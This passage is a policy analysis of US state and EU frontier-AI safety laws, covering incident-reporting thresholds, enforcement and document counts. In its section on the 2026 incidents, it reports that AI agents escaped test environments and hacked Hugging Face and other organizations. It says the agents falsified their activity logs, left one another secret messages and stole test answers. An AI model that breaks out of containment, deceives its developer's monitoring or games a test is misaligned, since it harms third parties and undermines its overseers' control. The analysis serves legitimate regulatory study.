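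The act's list of people an employee may tell does not include journalists. Employees whose jobs the act does not cover, such as a salesperson who overhears something alarming, have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Illinois copied the internal reporting channel and the ban on retaliation, but not the provisions on lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets no penalty for retaliation and creates no private right of action, so a dismissed employee would probably have to sue under the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place. New York's final act has no whistleblower section. CSIS notes that the EU's AI Act falls under a general whistleblowing directive that is already quite strict.

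### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's duties but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and gives the regulator more power. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules that require more information after an incident, and developers need its approval to provide internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly.

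A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The filing requirement is closer to licensing than anything else in the state laws, but a company can file without showing that its model is safe.

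Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, although CSIS lists the deadline as 15 days. The state's requirements for a framework and an annual audit begin on 1 January 2028. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

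The Illinois audit covers whether a developer complies with the act, which includes following its own framework. Because the audit does not cover whether the framework is good enough, a company with very loose thresholds could pass every year.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. CSIS points out that the Act words these four duties broadly and leaves the details to the Code of Practice. For example, the Code calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find suitable experts.

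The European penalties are also much larger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

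| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 | duties in August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty of the largest developers | publish and follow a framework | publish and follow a framework | publish and follow a framework; annual audit | assess and reduce systemic risk |
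| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | no separate deadline |
| Whistleblowers | can sue under the act | no provision | protected, but the act provides no lawsuit | general EU directive |
| Enforcer | attorney general; employees in retaliation cases | attorney general; new office for disclosure statements | attorney general; emergency management agency for disclosure statements | European Commission |
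| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

### Developers set their own thresholds

All three state laws require large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but none of the laws sets those thresholds. Suppose two companies release equally capable models that can give a biology graduate significant help with a dangerous pathogen but cannot guide a complete beginner through every step. Neither company adds extra safeguards. The first had promised them for any model that gives a graduate significant help, and the second only for a model that can guide a beginner through every step. The attorney general can sue the first company for breaking its promise, but the second has not broken its promise.

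The law therefore exposes the more cautious company to greater legal risk, which gives every company a reason to promise little or write vaguely. The law limits this somewhat, because a framework that ignored any of the ten required matters would not comply, and New York requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail". Journalists, customers and competitors can also compare the published documents, but they cannot make a company adopt a stricter threshold.

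Read literally, SB 53 would also let a company weaken its own framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old version would have blocked, and publish the change with its reasons at the end of the month. The attorney general could argue that the company must follow the framework it has published, so an unpublished change does not count yet. The legislature could settle the question by making changes take effect only when they are published.

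European providers that follow the Code of Practice also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. But the duty to reduce systemic risk is in the AI Act itself, so the Commission can decide that a provider's criteria are too lax to meet that duty.

### Loss of control that injures nobody

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
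- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, the developer does not have to report the theft unless it leads to injury or death. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone switches it off an hour later, the escape is not a critical safety incident unless the model hurt someone or used the kind of deception described in the fourth category to escape.

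This also weakens the 24-hour rule. The rule applies to a critical safety incident that poses an imminent danger, so in most cases a developer does not have to warn the authorities until people have been harmed. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their shorter deadlines do not apply to events outside it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Recommendations to California that appear with LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* cite this breach to show that SB 53's thresholds are too high or too uncertain. No physical injury is on record, so deception is the only SB 53 category that could plausibly apply. Some of the models falsified transcripts of their own activity, which looks like deception against the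 developer. But OpenAI would have had to decide whether this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI thinks no developer can make that judgment with confidence.

LawAI would instead require reports of events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, carrying out a cyberattack on its own or having its unreleased weights stolen, whether or not anyone is harmed. This would be a better rule because a warning is most useful before anyone is hurt, and a company can tell much more easily whether a model left its test environment than whether catastrophe has become more likely. The Office of Emergency Services would receive more reports of minor events, but it could sort them by severity. In Executive Order N-9-26, Governor Newsom has already asked state agencies to recommend a definition that covers incidents like the Hugging Face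 breach.

The AI Act has a different gap in its definition of a serious incident, which the drafters wrote for finished AI systems before they added the rules on models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to LawAI, "property" probably means physical objects, so a break-in that affected only data might not count. The Commission's guidelines and the Code add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts.

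It is uncertain how far the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally and never places on the EU market. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives a company unsure whether to report in Europe a reason to do so.

### Who can enforce the duties

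Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their acts. These limits protect developers from suits over trivial errors in a document, but they make enforcement depend on the priorities of one office in each state.

Enforcement also depends on information that the office may not have. In California, a first incident report only has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, although other agencies have general powers to investigate. The summaries on internal use cover whatever assessments the company chose to make, so a company that assesses less closely has less to disclose.

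Employees are therefore probably the best source of evidence that a company has broken its framework. New York's higher penalties may matter less than its lack of a whistleblower section, because a larger fine does little to deter companies if nobody outside the company learns of the violation.

The gaps are smaller for a company that operates in all three states. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) says the laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. California adds employees' right to sue, New York adds a regulator that can write rules, and Illinois adds an outside auditor whose published findings the other two states' attorneys general can read.

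### Are these only disclosure laws?

Critics object that these laws let a company do almost anything as long as it publishes a document first. California's omissions are good evidence for this. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements for a full shutdown capability, safety duties before training, and annual audits. CSIS calls the measures that have spread most widely the "minimum common denominator" that the parties could accept. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who argued in the European debate on outside evaluation that companies should not "grade their own homework".

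The main reply, in John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), is that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments and is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that much of the act writes into law what large companies already claim to do, which stops a less careful competitor from gaining an advantage by doing less.

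California's SB 53 does more than require disclosure. Companies promised at Seoul in 2024 not to release models with intolerable risks, but no one could penalize them for breaking that promise. A large developer that now puts the same promise in its framework can face a penalty in California for breaking it. For that developer, SB 53 works as a ban on releasing such models, though the developer wrote the ban itself and can rewrite it.

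But the critics are right about a company that makes no such promise. If its framework says only that managers will "consider" further safeguards before releasing a dangerous model, the managers can consider them, reject them and release the model anyway. The penalty is also too small to deter a rich company by itself. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in more than the maximum penalty for one violation every hour. Bad publicity and lawsuits from injured people are probably stronger deterrents.

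These laws are best understood as enforceable self-regulation. That was a reasonable start in 2025, when officials had little experience judging companies' safety measures, but it leaves the most important decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the company that profits from the release.

Newsom now wants more than this. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including the "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November his office released what it called next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). On 2 December, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that he planned a further order to let agencies prepare for new AI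 laws before the Legislature passes them.

### Could the terms shape negligence claims?

People whose injuries a model helped cause may be able to sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused their injury. All three state laws leave existing rights and remedies in place, so they do not block such claims.

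Brookings overstates what SB 53 does when it describes the catastrophic-risk standard as "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, but SB 53 mentions "due care" only in a finding, which creates no duty by itself. In that finding, the legislature says safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

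The documents that developers must publish are likely to matter more in court than the finding. Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, and promises in its framework to filter out such requests. The company turns the filter off to save money, and an attacker then uses the model to injure 12 people. The report makes it hard for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and the framework shows which precaution the company itself thought necessary. Negligence law has no minimum number of victims, so it could apply even though 12 is far below SB 53's threshold.

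American courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as negligence in itself, if the violation caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. Turning off the promised filter might count as such a violation, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework. Publishing the transparency report two weeks late would not, because the delay injured nobody. In New York and Illinois, the company could object that using the statute this way brings back the private lawsuits those legislatures ruled out. The injured people could answer that they are suing for negligence, and that the framework is only evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

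The same documents can also help the developer. A developer that kept every promise in a thorough framework has good evidence that it took care, and New York's act expressly leaves large developers free to argue that someone else, such as the attacker, was responsible. But a developer's lawyers will also see that each specific promise gives a future plaintiff something to cite, which is another reason to keep the framework vague. Legislatures could counter this by telling courts to give a developer credit for a detailed framework that it followed, and none for a vague one.

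## How the terms have been applied since the laws took effect

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and on 2 August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report what had happened. In Europe, some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to a company's tests.

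### California's portal and the first complaint

Developers send their SB 53 reports to the Office of Emergency Services through a secure online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The portal accepts critical safety incident reports, which the public can also submit, and the summaries of internal-use assessments that large developers must send the state. The office says that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

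In November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The guide still treats the level of detail in a company's framework as a choice for California to make. The choice matters because each company has to translate the statute's casualty figure into something it can test. If the framework stays general, outsiders cannot tell whether the company's idea of a catastrophe is stricter or looser than the statute's.

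Some of the guide's contributors have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert report behind it, now works at Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services. They still concede that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

Fortune (2026) reported in February that an AI watchdog had publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI said it believed it was complying, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Settling such an accusation requires comparing what the company promised in its framework with what it did, but the public can read only the framework.

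### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, at least one of them unreleased. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and had confined the agents to an environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

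KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own within days. In Anthropic's case, a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents took over a German website.

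### Did SB 53 require a report?

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local found that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either.

Without a physical injury, the hack could qualify only under the law's category for deceptive models. That category has three conditions, which Arnold and Llerena, who work at LawAI, examined in July:

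- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it. This was arguably true, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They thought this the hardest condition to meet, since the hack injured no one and did limited financial damage.

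Evidence on the first condition came in late August, after Snow had answered, when the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported on the hack. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages, which, together with the faked activity logs, make deception hard to deny. A spokesperson for the office nevertheless told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents.

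The dispute is about the third condition. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, and agents that can break into one company without help may be able to do the same to a bank or a hospital network. But stealing test answers reveals little about whether a model could do harm on the scale the definition requires. Both readings are reasonable, but the developer chooses between them first. If it decides that the risk has not materially increased, the state may never learn of the event.

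OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test, but legislators had a different kind of event in mind when they wrote SB 53. One finding in AGORA's copy of the law describes incident reports as valuable for monitoring the "post-deployment impacts" of AI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached the reporting thresholds when the law passed.

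Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. The bill would have required outside audits from 2026 and the ability to shut a model down, so the state would probably have known more about OpenAI's precautions. It is much less certain that an auditor would have prevented the escape. Wiener was also running for Congress and had an interest in saying that events had proved him right.

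Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard, its first year was disappointing. The public learned about the Hugging Face hack from the victim, from OpenAI, and from researchers OpenAI chose to admit. OpenAI limited those researchers to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

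### Proposals to widen the definition

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major laboratory to request changes to SB 53, asking California to strengthen a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

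OpenAI's definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack, and it has the advantage of not requiring an injury or a judgment about future catastrophes. But it applies only when a third party is involved, so it would not cover a model that copied itself onto its developer's own servers and falsified the records. People worried about loss of control most want to know about this kind of event.

California Governor Newsom's recommendations of 18 November go much further. The state would set baseline safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to each company, and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, to reduce "the risk of catastrophic harm". That phrase is looser than SB 53's defined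 term, and legislators would have to decide whether the numerical thresholds in SB 53's definition still apply.

The governor's office justifies the proposals with "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited outside platforms. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and these incidents provide some of that evidence. Alondra Nelson, who had criticized the narrow focus of federal AI policy, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. California has also enacted SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations to assess models, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a Democratic member of Congress wanted to add wording on containment to the bill.

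### Investigations and a lawsuit

State officials could demand answers from OpenAI whether or not the hack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. On 3 August, fifteen states sent the company a letter demanding an explanation and telling it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced the coalition. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena. That investigation concerns consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), so Alabama could act without a frontier AI statute.

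| Authority | Step in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general | letter, 3 August | demand for transparency |
| California Office of Emergency Services | no report required, 10 August | SB 53's "critical safety incident" |
| Alabama attorney general | subpoena, 24 August | consumer protection law |
| California attorney general | subpoena in September, lawsuit in November | alleged lack of safeguards and monitoring |
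| European Commission | requests for information, October | AI Act |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state laws. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

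Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the accusation that the company made agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. SB 53 does not prescribe particular safeguards, so to win under that act on these facts, the state would have to show either that OpenAI's framework promised such measures and the company did not deliver them, or that the company misled the public. Other state laws do not depend on a company's framework promises, so they are more useful against a company that promised little.

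Bonta's office was also addressing harms that SB 53 does not cover. In February, the attorney general was building an AI accountability program and investigating xAI over sexual images its chatbot produced without people's consent, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

### What an empty record would mean

A shortage of penalties under SB 53 would not show that companies were obeying it. CalMatters (2025) reported that the incident reports are confidential and that even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted. Outsiders will not know how many reports the office has received until the first anonymized totals arrive in January 2027. They also do not know whether the attorney general has quietly examined and dropped a complaint.

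"It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing. The German incident illustrates the problem, because the public learned of it from journalists about four months later. OpenAI's silence about it does not seem to have broken SB 53, though, because the law did not cover the incident. A company could have several alarming failures in its laboratories and follow every reporting rule without having to report any of them to the state.

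The January totals may therefore show less about compliance than people hope. A total of zero could mean that companies are complying and nothing has met the law's very high thresholds, or that companies are ignoring the law. The summaries of internal-use assessments are a better check because large developers must send them on a regular schedule whether or not anything has gone wrong, so the office can notice if one is missing.

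### "Systemic risk" and the Commission's questions

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said on 14 October that the AI Office had begun enforcing the AI Act's rules and had sent requests for information to developers. The questions concern security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), one question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

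On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some press reports had described the companies as under investigation since October, but by 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, let alone found that either company had broken the law.

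The incidents fit the European vocabulary better than California's. The Code of Practice lists cyber offense and loss of control among the four systemic risks that providers must always assess, and agents that leave a test environment and hack a company involve both. Whether a risk can spread through the value chain also matters under the Act. Hugging Face is therefore a worrying target. Many businesses download the models it hosts, so an attacker who tampered with those models could pass the damage on to all of them. There is no sign that OpenAI's agents tried this.

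The requirement of a significant impact on the Union market is harder to satisfy, which may explain why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organizations in the EU. The German website could help answer that question if the Commission also looks into the May incident. But systemic risk covers what could happen as well as what did, and a provider has to assess it in advance. The Commission would need to show that the companies had failed to assess or reduce a risk that their models plainly posed, not that the hack harmed the European economy.

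### Is research exempt?

The companies' best defense may be that the AI Act did not apply to the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Legal experts told Euronews in October that this exemption covered the incidents, since both happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg disagreed and thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

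The exemption is clearly meant to let a laboratory find out whether a model is dangerous without first meeting every rule for a commercial product. Companies would test less if safety testing brought legal risk and skipping it did not. OpenAI's test was intended to measure a danger that the Act addresses.

However, the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once the model is inside another company's computers. The companies would reply that they never intended to test anything outside the laboratory, and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one. On the wording alone, the companies probably have the stronger argument.

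The Commission has a stronger case if a model was already on the European market when it was tested, because the exemption covers only activity before a model goes on the market. It could also rely on the companies' other models, because a provider that sells a model with systemic risk must assess what that model could do, and an escape by a closely related model is relevant evidence. Neither argument applies to a new model that a company has never released, which may be the most capable one it has.

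California's SB 53 applies inside the laboratory but, according to officials, required no report of the hack. The EU's AI Act may not apply inside the laboratory, though it sets no casualty threshold for systemic risk. A law that applied there and had no such threshold would have covered the incident.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

Trump's December 2025 order aimed to restrain state AI laws through federal lawsuits, conditions on funding, and Congress. The Federal Communications Commission had already issued a notice in September 2025 suggesting that it might use its own powers to preempt those laws. A week after Trump signed the order, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general wrote to oppose the commission's idea, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

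The company xAI sued that month to block a different California law, which makes developers reveal their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A developer could still object that a state may not force it to publish its opinion of its own product's dangers.

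None of this had displaced the state frontier laws by November 2026. California was running its reporting portal, and its governor was proposing to extend the rules. After Trump signed the order, New York amended its act and Illinois passed a new one, so the threat of federal action did not stop either legislature from adopting the term "catastrophic risk".

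## Counts of official documents and what scholars conclude from them

Three American states have statutes on catastrophic risk from AI, but governments have produced hundreds of other texts on AI since 2020. Several research groups have sorted those texts by the kinds of risk they mention. Their counts show that a minority of US federal documents mention catastrophic risk and that few mention loss of control. The counts are weaker evidence on whether this language declined after 2024, because the published figures pool several years.

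### Counts of US federal documents

Most of this research uses AGORA, the archive that CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory maintains. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive launched in July 2024 with several hundred texts and covered US federal laws from 2020 to 2023 especially well. Its editors list the AI-related sections of long laws separately, so one defense act can produce many entries.

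The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 entries from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, most of them from annual defense acts. Security was the most common risk-related theme, followed by reliability and safety. Very few entries placed concrete requirements on AI systems. The "safety" label is broad, covering both a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks and work on keeping military systems running without GPS.

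The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, has classified a larger set. For its *MIT AI Governance Map*, researchers used a language model to score more than 1,000 documents from the AGORA archive as it stood on 23 March 2026. The documents are mostly American and usually refer broadly to "AI systems" or "AI models". The initiative found a lack of emphasis on frontier systems.

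The most useful figures from this project are in a study by Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They took 684 federal documents, including bills, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the model decided whether a document ignored it, mentioned it briefly, or described specific measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. Three of the 24 are close to what California calls catastrophic risk:

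- AI with dangerous capabilities: 123 documents (18%), of which 40 describe measures in detail;
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm: 112 documents (16%), 48 in detail;
- AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes: 38 documents (6%), 10 in detail.

These categories overlap because "dangerous capabilities" also includes weapons and hacking. Depending on the overlap, between 123 and 273 documents mention at least one of the three. Weaknesses in AI systems that attackers could exploit appear in 332 documents, unfair discrimination in 87, and environmental harm in 38, the same number as for AI pursuing its own goals. But federal documents that mention weapons and mass harm are unusually likely to propose something specific. Only two other risks had a higher share of detailed treatment.

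The study covers only federal documents, so it leaves out the three state laws. It also ends before Trump's June 2026 order and the FRONTIER Act.

### Comparisons across countries

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) documents the vocabulary of AI risk before the turn toward competitiveness. The researchers read eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. They coded every line by hand and found 314 distinct risks, which they grouped under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. None of the headings is about catastrophe. All three governments named risks including discrimination, privacy violations and the "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which is the closest of these to loss of control. Only 6 of the 13 sets of company policies discussed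 that last risk explicitly.

Catastrophe lacks a heading partly because of how the researchers chose their documents. They wanted rules on what people may use AI for, so they excluded companies' responsible scaling policies, which guide decisions about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Those were the company documents most likely to discuss biological weapons and hacking.

The 2024 study also found that far more risks were mentioned than regulated. The EU's AI Act and data protection law together named 23 mid-level categories of risk, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven.

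*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same gap in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, up to 30 July 2026. None of the 20 has a frontier developer, which the researchers define by the computing threshold in California's SB 53. France and Canada are included because Mistral and Cohere have apparently not trained a model that large. The researchers count individual provisions rather than documents, in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

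Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions in the sample have provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires a developer to evaluate its model.

There is no good worldwide count of AI laws to compare with these figures. The Stanford AI Index tracks bills passed in G20 countries, but Schwab and colleagues point out that those countries include only 11 of their 20 jurisdictions.

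### How counts can mislead

Keyword counts miss ideas that have changed names. A search for "catastrophic" or "frontier" would find nothing in Biden's 2023 order, although the order created the only federal reporting duties for the most powerful models. A search for "artificial intelligence" will miss some new federal documents because Trump has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead.

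A language model can recognize an idea under another name, but it also makes mistakes. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the researchers chose their model by comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a very small test for a rare subject. If 6% of documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, a random sample of six would include none of them about 70% of the time. Small error rates also matter more for rare subjects. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the documents that do not discuss this risk, about 13 of the 38 it flagged would be mistakes.

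The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its model tends to overestimate coverage when a document contains governance language. It considers the model too unreliable on one category, "governance failure", to support any conclusion. I have the same doubt about "competitive dynamics", which is meant to cover the danger that an AI race leads to unsafe products.

Hung and colleagues report 251 documents in that category, and many of them probably just call for beating China.

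Counts also give every document equal weight, so a bill that dies in committee counts as much as a law. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a learnbydoingwithsteven blog summary of the MIT project's April 2026 update, reports that 44% of the documents classed as binding law were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals. In Hung and colleagues' sample, a section on fellowships for flood researchers that mentions AI as a possible research priority counts as one document, as does a major executive order.

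Copying causes the opposite problem, because it can make one decision look like several. CSIS notes that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the same casualty threshold of 50 as the three state laws. These would appear in a count as four legislatures agreeing on a number, though only California's chose it independently. A Michigan bill that keeps the older figure of 100 is better evidence of what its drafters thought. CSIS also found that many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups, some with the same philanthropic funders, worked on both the American bills and the European Code of Practice, so agreement between the two continents is not fully independent either.

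### Three terms in twelve texts

The table below compares five major texts from before January 2025 with seven from that month onward. "Yes" means that a text uses the term in a definition or in its main statements about AI models and their dangers.

| Text | "Catastrophic" | "Systemic risk" | "Frontier" | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before January 2025** | | | | |
| Biden's Order 14110, 2023 | no | no | no | yes, until revoked |
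| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | no | no | yes | no |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | no | yes | no | yes |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | no | no | yes | no, vetoed |
| **From January 2025** | | | | |
| Trump's Order 14179, 2025 | no | no | no | no |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | no | no | no | no |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | yes | no | yes | yes |
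| New York's amended RAISE Act, 2026 | yes | no | yes | from January 2027 |
| Trump's Order 14409, 2026 | no | no | yes | no |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | yes | no | yes | from January 2027 |
| Paris Call, 2026 | no | yes | yes | no |

The share of texts that use "catastrophic" rises from one in five to three in seven, but the three later texts are all state laws that share a definition. If they count as one text, the later figure is also one in five. The same adjustment leaves "frontier" at three in five and "systemic risk" at one in five in both periods. With so few texts, the exact match is a coincidence, but the adjustment shows how much of the apparent growth comes from copying.

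The word "catastrophic," which appeared in a non-binding declaration before 2025, has appeared in statutes since then.

### Did the vocabulary become settled law?

CSIS's Laura Caroli sees "an emerging consensus" on regulating frontier models. She compares six state bills, the European Code of Practice, the companies' Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. If she is right, new binding laws should keep including these terms, and legislatures should rarely remove them. The state laws fit that prediction so far.

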